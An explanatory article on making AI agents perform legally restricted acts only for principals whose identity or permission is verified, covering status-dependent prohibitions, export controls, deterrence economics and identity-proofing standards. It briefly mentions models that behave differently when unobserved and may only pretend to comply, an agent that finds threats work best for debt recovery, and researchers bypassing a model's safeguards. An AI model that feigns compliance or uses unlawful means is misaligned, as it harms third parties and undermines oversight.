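# Identity verification as a condition for unlocking legally restricted AI conduct

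## When the same act is legal for one person and illegal for another

Identity verification as a condition for unlocking legally restricted conduct is a proposal in AI governance. It concerns AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out computer tasks with little supervision, such as sending messages, placing orders or writing and running software. An agent's principal is the person or organisation whose instructions it acts on. Under the proposal, an agent would refuse certain acts by default and perform them only for principals who have shown who they are, what the law permits them to do, or both. The proposal addresses a problem with the broader idea that AI agents should refuse to break the law, which is that the same act can be legal for one person and illegal for another.

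### Law-following AI

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) starts from a loyal agent, one that consistently acts for its principal's benefit and as the principal instructs. The paper calls an agent with no commitment beyond loyalty an AI henchman. A henchman obeys the law only when doing so serves its principal, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit because a traffic stop would expose the cargo. A law-following AI is also loyal, but only within the law. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) define it as an agent designed to refuse both illegal orders and illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. The restriction on means matters because an agent given a lawful task, such as recovering a debt, may find that threats work best. "Law-following AI" also refers to the policy of legally requiring this design.

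The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, is the model here. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that a human agent is obliged to follow instructions only if they are lawful, and is personally liable for an unlawful act even if the principal ordered it. AI agents have no such duties today. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, a plain-language version of the argument, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) compare demanding that AI follow the law to demanding that cows do, because no law currently applies to either. They want legislatures to make AI agents "legal actors", which would have duties but no rights.

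They want AI agents to follow a core of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs) rather than every law, since murder matters more than jaywalking. They are firm about regulating agents that exercise government power but undecided about how far to regulate private ones.

The workshop proceedings list several reasons to base an AI's constraints on law rather than on values the developer picks: legislatures enact laws democratically, the sources of law are few and known, and courts can settle disputes about what a law means. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, accepts most of the legal argument but doubts the engineering. Models have behaved well in tests and differently when they seemed to be unobserved, so an agent might only pretend to comply. The same doubt applies to any safeguard that relies on the agent following the law,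 including identity verification. Checking the principal's identity achieves little if the agent would have done the restricted act anyway for a stranger with a clever enough prompt.

### Three classes of prohibition

Companies already instruct their models to obey the law. O'Keefe and colleagues quote the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave, which includes the instruction to "comply with applicable laws". But even an agent that reliably obeyed the law as it understood it would have difficulty determining which laws are applicable, because the same act can be legal for one person and illegal for another.

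Someone might order such an agent to send a pharmacy a prescription for oxycodone, break into a company's network to find its weak points, or advise an interrogator on methods of torture.

In the United States, a doctor registered with the Drug Enforcement Administration may prescribe oxycodone, but for nearly everyone else prescribing it is a crime. An AI agent can receive the same order, word for word, from either. For breaking into a computer network, legality depends on the owner's permission rather than the tester's qualifications. Security firms do it every working day under contract with the owners, but sending the same commands to the same machines without permission is an offence. The UN Convention against Torture, by contrast, allows no exceptional circumstances to justify torture and rules out a superior's order as a defence, so nothing the agent could learn about its principal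 would make torture legal.

The three cases differ in the kind of fact that would make the act lawful. For the prescription, it is a fact about the actor, who must have a licence; in other cases it may be the actor's office, age or nationality. For the network, it is someone else's consent. No fact would make torture lawful, so the ban on it is an unconditional prohibition. The other two kinds of ban are both called status-dependent prohibitions, because having someone's consent is also a status that one person has and another lacks.

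Licences and consent still need different evidence. A licence belongs to its holder, lasts for years and is usually listed in a register. Consent covers a particular act or project, has limits and an end date, and the person who gave it can withdraw it. To check consent, an agent needs information about the network's owner, which even a perfect scan of the tester's passport can't provide. Some acts need both, such as surgery, which requires a licensed surgeon and the patient's agreement.

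One complication is that an act's class depends on how narrowly one describes the act. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a president who orders military AI agents to kill an election rival, which they do by hacking the rival's campaign bus and steering it off a bridge. Killing in general is status-dependent, because soldiers may lawfully kill enemy combatants in war, but nobody may lawfully kill a civilian rival. The killing would therefore be illegal even if the agents were certain that the order came from the president.

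A person's status is also rarely enough by itself to make an act legal. A registered doctor who prescribes oxycodone for no medical purpose still breaks the law, so proof of registration removes only one of the agent's reasons to refuse.

Better legal reasoning does not close this gap. O'Keefe and colleagues consider an agent that acts on its best prediction of how a court would rule when the law is unclear. But a court deciding whether a defendant held a registration looks at documents and hears witnesses, while the agent may have only a sentence typed by the person who wants the order carried out. Believing every such claim would leave the ban without force, but rejecting them all would deny doctors and security testers a tool they could lawfully use. The article ends with ten research questions, including which laws an agent should follow and how strictly, but none is about how the agent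 is to find out who its principal is.

### Identity, authentication, authority and accountability

A "verified user" can mean several things, and much confusion in this area comes from running them together.

Identity is who the principal is. Services usually establish it once, by identity proofing when the principal enrols. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) *Glossary* defines identity proofing as the processes used to "collect, validate, and verify information about a subject" to gain assurance in a claimed identity. Authentication checks at each later use that the person present is the one who enrolled, typically by a password, a cryptographic key or a device that only that person should control. Authority is the legal power to do or permit a particular act. Accountability is the practical ability to find a principal, impose a sanction and recover damages.

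Each of these can be present while another is missing:

| Present | Missing | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Authentication | A service checked a doctor's passport at enrolment. A visitor finds the doctor's session open and types an order. |
| Authentication | Accountability | The holder of a pseudonymous account logs in with the right key every day, and nobody could find that person after a crime. |
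| Identity | Authority | An accountant with a checked passport asks for an oxycodone prescription. |
| Authentication | Authority | A doctor logs in correctly a week after losing the registration to prescribe. |
| Identity | Accountability | A user with genuine documents lives beyond the reach of the courts and owns nothing that a victim could claim. |
| Accountability | Authority | A large, insured company orders a break-in at a competitor's network. A victim could easily sue it, and it has no permission. |

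A service can authenticate a user, or get evidence of their authority to permit an act, without knowing who they are. NIST expressly allows anonymous and pseudonymous accounts where a service has no need to know a person's real-life identity. Similarly, someone who proves control of a website by placing a code on it has given decent evidence that they can authorize a security test of that site, even if they use a pseudonym.

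Authority is the hardest of the four to keep separate, because engineers and lawyers use nearly the same word for different things. NIST uses "authorize" to mean deciding to grant access, typically by automatically checking a subject's attributes. The system's operator makes that decision, which can follow the operator's rules perfectly and still allow an act that the law forbids. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) make this complaint about the technical standards through which agents now reach tools and communicate with each other. These standards can establish that an agent had technical permission to act, but not under what legal authority it acted, whether anyone validly granted that authority, or who is responsible for the result. Blycha and colleagues argue for their own architecture, a registry that ties each agent to an identified legal person, but the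 gap they describe exists whether or not a registry is the right remedy.

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper from the US standards agency NIST, treats identification, authentication and authorization as separate matters and invites comments on how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action. The planned project covers agents inside enterprises and leaves for later external agents from untrusted sources, whose principals are hardest to check.

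Agency law uses the word "authority" in a third sense. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that an agent's actual authority comes from what the principal indicates, and includes implied authority to do what the agent reasonably understands the task to need. For example, an agent told to send a parcel overnight may pick the courier. Under the general rule that O'Keefe and colleagues cite, an agent's authority covers only acts that the principal could lawfully perform directly. An agent therefore cannot know the limits of its own authority without knowing something about its principal's. Statutes take precedence over this rule, so a registration that lets a doctor prescribe does not automatically let the doctor's software prescribe.

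### From anonymous users to public officials

AI providers know much more about some principals than others. When an anonymous user sends requests through an API, which connects other people's programs to a model, the provider sees the requests and a network address. A payment card ties the account to a bank's customer, unless the card is stolen or prepaid. Checked identity documents give a name and a face. A verified enterprise has an entry in a company register, a contract and usually assets to sue for, though the provider may not know which employee is using the model. A licensed professional is authorised to perform particular acts and could lose the licence for misconduct. A public official has the powers of an office, but legal immunities may make it hard to sue the official for abusing them.

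Under the proposal, a principal can unlock more of the restricted conduct when a provider can identify them better and others can hold them to account more easily. Principals who have passed the same checks and can unlock the same conduct form a tier.

A single scale of identity tiers, with each tier unlocking more conduct, fails because the tiers do not all add the same thing. A multinational company is far easier to sue than a country doctor, but only the doctor may prescribe oxycodone. A government official has more authority than the company and perhaps less accountability. A workable system has to match each check to the restriction it lifts. A drug registration would unlock prescriptions, and a network owner's permission would unlock a test of that network, but no tier would unlock help with torture. A user's tier can support proof of permission, because people who can be found have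 more reason not to lie, but it cannot replace that proof.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) makes a similar proposal, but for dangerous knowledge rather than illegal acts. In its example, a user asks which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. The user might be a vaccine researcher or someone who wants to build a virus that escapes the immune system. A safety system that sees only the text has to treat the two alike, so it either refuses the researcher or helps the attacker. It can try to guess the purpose from the rest of the conversation, but the user can invent that context.

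Wybitul would have the provider refuse such requests by default and sort sensitive topics into categories, each with its own check. In his example, basic biology stays open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an identity check, and the question about viral proteins requires a biosafety certificate. The identity check mainly deters misuse and leaves a trail for investigators, while the certificate is meant to show that the holder can handle dangerous material responsibly. Wybitul presents the scheme as a high-level proposal and has not tested it.

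His restrictions are also the provider's own. Explaining how antibodies recognise a virus is ordinarily lawful for anyone, so a company that declines to do it is applying its own policy. A company can waive that policy for whomever it likes, but it cannot waive a statute. If a provider switches off a cybersecurity filter for a vetted tester, the tester still needs permission from the owner of every network that the agent touches. So when a provider gives verified users fuller answers than strangers, this is good evidence that a system can connect a credential to a model's behaviour, but it does not show whether an agent would correctly recognise an exception to a legal ban.

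## What a verified identity adds: evidence of permission and someone to hold responsible

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two AI models that Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals. Fable and Mythos share one underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable to the public with heavy safeguards and gave Mythos, which has fewer, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. The department acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities.

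The order took effect immediately. It covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic suspended both models for every user because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). American citizens therefore lost access too, although the order didn't apply to them. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) called the practical effect a "global kill switch".

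### A nationality rule without a nationality check

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. Under this rule, known as the deemed export rule, an engineer in California who shows controlled chip designs to a French colleague in the same office has legally exported them to France. If the colleague holds a US green card, no export has occurred. The ban is therefore status-dependent, and the relevant status is the recipient's nationality or residence.

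An employer can follow such a rule because it knows its staff. The lawyers Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, whom the Cato Institute quotes, wrote that the export rules were built for "discrete transfers of static information between known parties". The Commerce Department sent its June order as an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that earlier letters of this type usually concerned specific counterparties, such as particular Chinese buyers of chip-making equipment. An exporter can check a customer against a name, but the June letter restricted a class that includes most of the world's population.

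Scanning passports would not have been enough. A green card takes its holder outside the rule, but a French passport does not show whether its holder has one. For people with several foreign citizenships, the most recent one normally counts. Where the answer is unclear, officials look at family, professional, financial and employment ties, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports*. A sign-up page could hardly do that. Passports can also mislead when a provider cares about something else, such as where a user lives. In November 2026, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* reported that some users said their accounts were closed after they verified with Chinese passports, while others kept their access.

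When the customer is a business, the account holder and the person using the model may be different. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned the law firm's clients that foreign staff could reach the models through internal tools and autonomous agents as well as by logging in. The account holder could be an American company, for example, while the person behind a particular prompt was a contractor from Canada. Anthropic could have verified the company without knowing anything about the contractor.

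Commentators disagree about whether the department had the power to issue the order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who sends a prompt and reads an answer never sees the model's weights or source code, so calling this a "release" of technology is a stretch. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software was not an export. Rozenshtein found the legal framework at least plausible on its face. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that Legion, a litigation-technology company and Anthropic customer, sued the government on 23 June.

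Whoever is right about the statute, anyone who must apply a rule that depends on people's status, but cannot find out who has that status, must apply it to everyone or to no one. A legally binding order that takes effect immediately makes a company more likely to apply the rule to everyone.

The department backed down in stages. On 26 June, according to Mayer Brown, it exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access. Fable, the public model, stayed off for another five days. So the model with fewer safeguards returned first, to organisations that the government could name. Because these organisations could let their foreign staff use Mythos,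 access now depended on whether the organisation was approved, which Anthropic could check, rather than on each user's nationality, which it could not.

The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for present and future models, and report malicious activity. None of these commitments concerned users' nationality. The episode ended because the government withdrew the rule, and the department kept the option of bringing it back.

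In November the same department restricted remote access to advanced chips, this time with an explicit duty to investigate customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) places that duty on data centres, foreign chip foundries and chip exporters, which must look for any direct or indirect ownership by persons in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo as part of the investigation. Tracing ownership takes work, but a seller of large amounts of computing power can ask for the documents before it signs a contract.

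### When a check makes release worthwhile

Verifying users' identities makes it possible to allow a request for some users rather than for everyone or no one. Verification can provide evidence that a request is more or less likely to be lawful, and it can make the user accountable if the request turns out to be part of a crime. A single passport scan may do a little of both, but the two functions fail in different circumstances.

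Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new information, shows how much the evidence is worth. Write "pass" for the event that a request gets through the check. Then:

P(unlawful | pass) = P(pass | unlawful) × P(unlawful) ÷ [P(pass | unlawful) × P(unlawful) + P(pass | lawful) × P(lawful)]

The left side is the probability that a request is unlawful given that it passed. It depends on how common unlawful requests were to begin with and on how often the check lets each kind through. The same rule is simpler in odds:

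odds of lawful after passing = odds before × [P(pass | lawful) ÷ P(pass | unlawful)]

If a check passes lawful and unlawful requests equally often, passing it doesn't make a request any more likely to be lawful. Anthropic could have added an "I am a US citizen" checkbox within an hour, but it would have learned almost nothing from the answers, because people who intend to break the law would tick it as readily as anyone else.

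Whether to release also depends on the stakes. If fulfilling a lawful request is worth B and fulfilling an unlawful one costs H, release pays when:

P(lawful | pass) × B > P(unlawful | pass) × H

In other words, the odds that the request is lawful have to exceed H ÷ B.

Suppose a provider receives 10,000 requests for a restricted act, 100 of them unlawful. Fulfilling a lawful request produces 1 unit of benefit, and fulfilling an unlawful one does 1,000 units of harm.

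| Policy | Lawful requests fulfilled | Unlawful requests fulfilled | Benefit | Harm | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release without a check | 9,900 | 100 | 9,900 | 100,000 | −90,100 |
| Check that passes 95% of lawful and 5% of unlawful requests | 9,405 | 5 | 9,405 | 5,000 | +4,405 |
| Check that passes 95% of lawful and 20% of unlawful requests | 9,405 | 20 | 9,405 | 20,000 | −10,595 |

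When harms are a thousand times larger than benefits, the provider can tolerate no more than about one unlawful request in a thousand. Without a check, the agent should therefore refuse, even though 99% of the people asking are acting lawfully. The stricter check screens out enough wrongdoers for the agent to comply, but the looser one does not. The looser check stops four in five wrongdoers and raises the lawful share of requests to 99.8%, but one in 471 of the requests that pass it is still unlawful.

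If a share q of unlawful requests passes, the benefit is 9,900 × 0.95 × 1 = 9,405 and the harm is 100 × q × 1,000 = 100,000q. The two are equal when q = 0.09405, so a check that passes 95% of lawful requests is worth having only if it passes fewer than about 9.4% of unlawful ones.

Anthropic applied similar reasoning to Fable. The company uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests for signs of danger, and sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless. It made this "safety margin" larger for Fable than for any earlier model and accepted that many legitimate users would have requests blocked. Good evidence about what a particular user is permitted to do would let a provider narrow the margin for that user without narrowing it for strangers.

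The 9.4% break-even rate depends on the assumptions rather than on the check, and it is sensitive to them. If the harm from an unlawful request is set at 10,000 instead of 1,000, the rate drops to 0.94%, and the stricter check in the table fails. The same passport-and-licence check might therefore be good enough for one restricted act but reckless for another.

The number of wrongdoers will not stay at 100 either. Once people know that a certain credential unlocks a certain act, those who want the act for bad reasons have a reason to turn up. With lawful demand unchanged, the stricter check stops paying when there are more than 188 unlawful requests. Nor will a wrongdoer necessarily give up after one refusal. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, about 14% of wrongdoers get through within three tries. That is too many even if every lawful request passes, in which case the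 break-even rate is 9.9%. A limit on attempts can matter as much as the quality of the check. (Real attempts are rarely independent: a forged licence that fails once will probably fail again, while an attacker who learns from the first refusal may do better on the second.)

B and H should also count only what release adds. Anthropic tested the vulnerability demonstration that had worried the government and found that every other model it tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. If a wrongdoer can get identical help elsewhere, refusing prevents little harm. Likewise, a lawful user with a good alternative loses little from a refusal. Both quantities are hard to estimate, and a provider that profits from release has an obvious incentive to underestimate the harm. A legislature may reasonably decide not to leave these estimates to the provider and require, say,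 a confirmed registration for every prescription, whatever the odds.

### Wrongdoers who use their real names

This arithmetic holds only if the check measures something related to whether a request is lawful. An identity check alone often doesn't, because an identified person may still lack authority. For example, a salesman who has left his company could ask an agent to copy its customer database and show a genuine passport. The check would give the same result for an honest salesman who still works there.

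Suppose that the provider in the example checks only identity, and that the check passes 95% of people who use their own names and 5% of those who use someone else's. All the lawful users give their own names. If 60 of the 100 unlawful requests also come from people using their own names, 57 of those get through, plus 2 of the other 40. The harm is then 59,000, against a benefit of 9,405. Harm and benefit are equal when 0.95r + 0.05(1 − r) = 0.09405, where r is the share of wrongdoers who use their own names. This gives an r of just under 5%, so an identity check can work as a screen only if nearly all wrongdoers use someone else's name.

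That may be roughly true of some crimes, such as large-scale fraud, which depends on false names. It is much less plausible for a stalker who wants to get into a former partner's email, an employee who looks up a neighbour's medical file, or a firm that wants a competitor's price list. These people often have accounts in good standing and have never thought of themselves as criminals.

A verified name can still help establish permission indirectly. A provider can use it to look someone up in a register of doctors, or to ask a network's owner whether a tester has a contract. The register or the owner then supplies the evidence of permission, and the name only ensures that the evidence concerns the right person. Where no such source exists, or nobody consults it, the prospect of punishment is the only protection an identity check provides against a wrongdoer who gives their real name.

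Deterrence affects the release calculation by reducing the number of unlawful requests. Suppose that the provider checks only identity and that 95% of requesters pass, whether or not their requests are lawful. Release is then worthwhile only if the threat of punishment deters more than 90 of the 100 wrongdoers from asking. If the provider also uses the looser permission check, which passes 20% of unlawful requests, the threat has to deter only 53. In this example, neither safeguard is good enough alone, but the two together might be. This is the best argument for asking for both a name and proof of permission, and it depends on how much having to give a name deters wrongdoers.

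### What an identified offender can lose

Economists usually model deterrence as a probability multiplied by a penalty. In the basic version set out by Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, a person commits a harmful act if the gain exceeds the chance of detection times the sanction. A fine can never take more than the offender has, so for present purposes the condition is:

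gain > p × min(S, W)

Here p is the chance that the offender faces a penalty, S is the penalty the law sets, and W is everything the offender has to lose.

Identity verification affects p, the probability that an offender is penalized. Polinsky and Shavell explain that victims who know who harmed them can sue, so the state can leave much of the enforcement to them, whereas finding unknown offenders requires police and public investigators. A provider's identity check does not itself tell victims who harmed them. It deters harm only if someone can trace the damage to an agent, trace the agent to an account, and get the provider to disclose who holds the account.

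Suppose a thief who owns $30,000 expects to make $20,000 by having an agent steal data whose loss will cost the victim $100,000. An anonymous thief with a 5% chance of being caught faces an expected loss of $1,500 and goes ahead. Verification that raises the chance to 60% raises the expected loss to $18,000, which is still too little to deter the theft. If the thief could pay the full $100,000, the expected loss would be $60,000, far more than the gain. A thief who owns only $15,000 would go ahead even if detection were certain, because the most they could lose is less than the $20,000 they expect to make.

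This is the judgment-proof problem, which arises when people cannot pay what a court orders. The standard analysis is Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). In his example, an injurer with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. Raising a fine beyond what the offender owns therefore adds no deterrence. Polinsky and Shavell divide the harm by the chance of detection to get the fine that makes expected punishment equal to the harm. For the data theft, that is $100,000 ÷ 0.6, or about $167,000. A lower chance of detection requires a larger fine, which fewer people can pay.

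Shavell's model is about accidents, and it applies to careless principals as much as to thieves. For example, a small security firm's agent might stray from a client's network into a neighbour's and cause a $100,000 loss. Proper supervision costs $5,000 and cuts the chance of this from 20% to 10%. A firm that would pay the full loss supervises the agent because doing so saves it $10,000 in expected damages. A firm with only $30,000 in assets doesn't supervise, because it would save just $3,000, less than the supervision costs.

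The result changes if the firm is liable only when it failed to take proper care. Supervision then removes its liability entirely, saving it an expected $6,000 (20% of $30,000), so even the poor firm finds supervision worth paying for. Shavell proves more generally that a negligence rule still leads injurers to take proper care at levels of wealth where strict liability no longer does. This favours a law on AI agents that specifies what verified principals must do (keep the client's written consent, limit the agent to listed machines) and excuses those who do it from liability.

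A person can lose more than money. Polinsky and Shavell recommend imprisonment only after fines have reached the limit of an offender's wealth, because prisons are expensive. A doctor can also lose a licence worth decades of income. This is an advantage of tiers for licensed professionals, because even a young doctor with student debts and no savings has a great deal at stake. Tiers for public officials may lack this advantage, because immunities may leave officials with nothing to lose for acts attributed to them.

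Another way around the limit is to penalise the dangerous act rather than the harm. Suppose a false claim of permission has a 1% chance of leading to $1 million in damage. Someone with $30,000 cannot pay $1 million, but can pay a $10,000 penalty, which equals the expected harm from the false claim. Polinsky and Shavell note this advantage of act-based sanctions where offenders have limited assets. The penalty depends on detecting false claims that have not yet hurt anyone, so it would work best if the network's owner or the licensing body got a notice each time someone used its name to unlock an act.

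Mistakes about who did something weaken deterrence. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, acquitting the guilty lowers the expected penalty for breaking the law, and convicting the innocent reduces the benefit of obeying it. If courts free one in five of the guilty people before them and convict one in ten of the innocent, a given fine loses 30% of its deterrent effect. Stolen accounts invite both errors, since the evidence points to the account holder instead of the thief. If a provider checks a passport at enrolment but then accepts a weak password, its records may incriminate the wrong person.

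### Offenders abroad, shell companies and irreversible harm

An offender in another country may be rich and identified, but the victim's courts cannot reach the person or the money without help from a foreign government. In *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish this problem, which lowers the chance that the offender pays, from the judgment-proof problem, which limits the amount the offender can pay. If distance cuts the chance of punishment to a tenth, a fine ten times as large restores the deterrent in theory, provided that the offender has the money and the courts sometimes succeed. Where a foreign state protects the offender, the chance is close to zero, and raising the fine does not help. The June order cited the risk that the models would reach foreign military-intelligence services, whose officers have little reason to fear an American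 lawsuit.

A person can exploit the ceiling by registering a shell company for a small fee, leaving it with no assets, and opening an account in its name. The company will pass a check against the company register because it is registered, but victims who sue it will collect nothing. In the formula, p may be close to 1 while W is close to zero, so the product is also close to zero. Verification adds deterrence here only if it identifies the people who own and control the company and the law can then punish them. Limited liability is designed to protect owners from the company's debts, but criminal penalties can still reach an owner who personally gave the order.

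A law could instead require people to hold a minimum level of assets or buy liability insurance before they take on a risky activity. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that such requirements can improve decisions about whether to take on the activity and how carefully to run it. Poor injurers have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. In his earlier example, seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for losses that the injurer with $30,000 would never have borne. But the requirements can also shut out people with few assets who would have behaved well, such as a skilled security tester who works alone. And when insurers cannot observe how careful their customers are, cover makes the customers less careful. Agents might ease this problem a little, since an insurer could ask to see the logs. Insurers are also unlikely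 to pay for deliberate crimes, so compulsory cover does more to reduce carelessness than malice.

Irreversible harm is the hardest case for accountability. A penalty deters only people who believe, before they act, that they will face it and who care if they do. If deterrence fails, a court can sometimes make a thief return the money, but it cannot bring back the dead or make stolen medical records secret again. Very large harms also exceed almost anyone's assets. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses because it has only a hundred million to lose. Once liability reaches the most an offender can pay, further victims add nothing to the bill. That matters for agents because they can repeat an act thousands of times before anyone notices the first.

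The release condition becomes stricter as the potential harm grows. If the harm from an unlawful request is set at 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, the check in the example can let through only about one wrongdoer in 10,600. Deterrence could make up some of the difference by discouraging most potential wrongdoers, but those who remain would have the least to lose, and would include people who do not expect to survive the crime. A verified name should therefore count for very little towards unlocking acts this harmful. The agent needs proof of permission that comes from someone other than the person asking. Where no proof could be reliable enough, it should refuse, however well it knows its principal.

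## How identities are checked, and what know-your-customer rules have achieved

Before a provider can hold a principal responsible, it has to link an account to a real person. Online, this usually takes a few minutes and requires a passport. The US government's standard for it is SP 800-63-4, which NIST revised in 2025. The volume on enrolment, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), covers people but not companies or software, and it doesn't address whether a person is entitled to a particular service.

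### From a passport to a login

Suppose a doctor opens an account with an AI provider that follows the standard. The provider, or a specialist firm it hires, first collects one or two pieces of evidence, such as her passport, and enough details to distinguish her from anyone else with her name. The standard requires an identifier from government records, such as the passport number, and recommends also collecting her name, date of birth and an address.

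Next, the provider checks that the passport is genuine and that the details on it are correct. It needs both checks because a forged passport can show a real person's details, and a genuine one can show an old name. Trained staff or software look for signs of tampering and for security features such as holograms. The provider then compares the details with a reliable source, ideally the records of the office that issued the passport.

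The provider now knows that the doctor exists and that the passport is hers, but someone else might have submitted it. The provider therefore compares the passport photo with a live image of the applicant's face. The standard also allows other methods, such as posting a code to the doctor's address or having her log in to her bank account. It rules out quiz questions about, say, her previous addresses, which a stranger with leaked data could answer.

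If everything matches, the provider creates the account and links it to one or more authenticators, the passwords, devices or keys the doctor will use to sign in. It also sends a notice to a postal address or phone number it has checked, with instructions for disputing the enrolment. This notice may alert the doctor if a thief has used her passport to enrol.

Temoshok and colleagues define three identity assurance levels (IALs), each of which adds to the one below:

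| Level | What the check involves | What it should limit |
|---|---|---|
| No proofing | Nothing links the account to a real person | – |
| IAL1 | The provider checks the applicant's details against reliable sources and takes some steps to confirm that they belong to the applicant | Automated mass sign-ups, invented identities, misuse of leaked personal data |
| IAL2 | The applicant supplies more evidence, and the provider checks more strictly that the applicant owns it | Simple forgeries, stolen documents, attempts to trick staff |
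| IAL3 | A trained examiner deals with the applicant directly at a site that the provider controls, and records a biometric such as a face or fingerprint | Better forgeries, and later denials of having enrolled |

A provider can carry out the two lower levels entirely online. The highest requires the user to visit an office or a supervised kiosk. That is a lot to ask for routine uses such as help with a spreadsheet, but perhaps reasonable when someone wants an agent to probe a power company's network.

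A companion volume sets three separate levels for later logins. The lowest requires only a password. The middle level requires two different factors, such as a password and a code from an app. The highest requires a cryptographic key that cannot be copied off its device and will not work on a fake login page, which is why some AI access programmes ask for hardware keys.

AI companies have begun to run checks like these. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, some users who want certain capabilities must show a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. An outside firm, Persona, collects the images, and the process usually takes less than five minutes. Anthropic does not accept mobile driver's licences. NIST counts them as evidence, and it reserves its highest grade for documents with data that the issuer has digitally signed. Software can check a signature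 mathematically, but it can only assess a photographed card by its appearance.

### Forged, stolen and rented identities

No identity check catches every impostor. The NIST standard allows face-matching software to accept a stranger's face at most once in 10,000 comparisons and to reject the document's real owner at most once in 100. Out of a million honest applicants, up to 10,000 could therefore fail to match their own passports, so a provider needs another way to check them. The standard also limits error rates for people of a particular sex, age or skin tone to at most 25% above the overall rate.

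The 1-in-10,000 limit applies to strangers who show their own faces. For online checks, NIST also requires a separate test that a live person is present, because an impostor could hold up a mask or a photograph of the real owner. This test must accept fewer than 7% of fakes, a ceiling about 700 times higher than the one for strangers' real faces. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of success, about 20% of impostors would get through within three tries, more than twice the break-even rate in the earlier example.

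The comparison overstates the danger in that the impostor also needs a document that passes inspection. But it also understates it, because a camera test does not measure how well the software handles synthetic video that never went through the camera. The 2025 standard has separate requirements for detecting such forged media. Limiting retries would help, but it would also turn away some genuine users. Anthropic allows several attempts because most failures come from problems such as bad lighting, which a new photo fixes.

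The standard also requires providers to check death records, to stop thieves from enrolling as people who have died. NIST recommends checking whether a phone number has recently moved to a new device, how long the applicant's email or phone account has existed, and whether one device is enrolling many people. A provider may search its records for the same face under another name, but a person must review any match before the provider turns the applicant away. Because staff can be bribed, the standard also requires controls against collusion by the people who inspect documents.

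None of these measures stops a real person from passing the check under their own identity and then selling or renting out the account. They would pass even an IAL3 check, because the document is genuine and the face matches. A login key that nobody can copy makes sharing harder, but the account holder can still log in and let someone else type.

Remedies for the sale or sharing of verified accounts have to come after enrolment. A provider can ask for another live face image before a restricted act, or suspend an account whose location and device suddenly change. It can also make account holders responsible for what others do with their accounts, but that does little to deter someone with nothing to lose, and buyers will pay more for an account that unlocks more conduct.

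### Checking a company

A provider can't check a company by comparing a face with a photograph, so it can start with an official register, which will confirm that a company with that name and number exists and is still active. This check is quick, but a shell company with no assets would pass it.

The provider therefore also needs to know the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company. A common threshold for ownership is 25%, counting indirect stakes. Someone who owns 60% of a holding company that owns half of the customer has a 30% stake and counts as a beneficial owner. Five partners with 20% each fall below the threshold, so rules usually also require the name of someone who runs the company. Each of these people then has to go through a personal identity check, which has the error rates already described.

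Providers may still have to do this work where a public register of owners exists, because several such registers have relied on owners to tell the truth about themselves. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) found in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* that the British register required no proof and listed a Mr XXXXXX and a Mr Jesus Christ living in "Heaven". Britain began requiring directors and owners to verify their identities in November 2025.

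Finally, the provider has to check that the applicant is authorized to act for the company. If an employee opens an account in a hospital's name, the company register shows that the hospital exists and her passport shows who she is, but neither shows that the hospital agreed. A director listed in the register can usually bind the company. For anyone else, the provider needs a document that grants the authority, such as a board resolution, or confirmation from someone at the hospital, reached through contact details that the applicant didn't supply.

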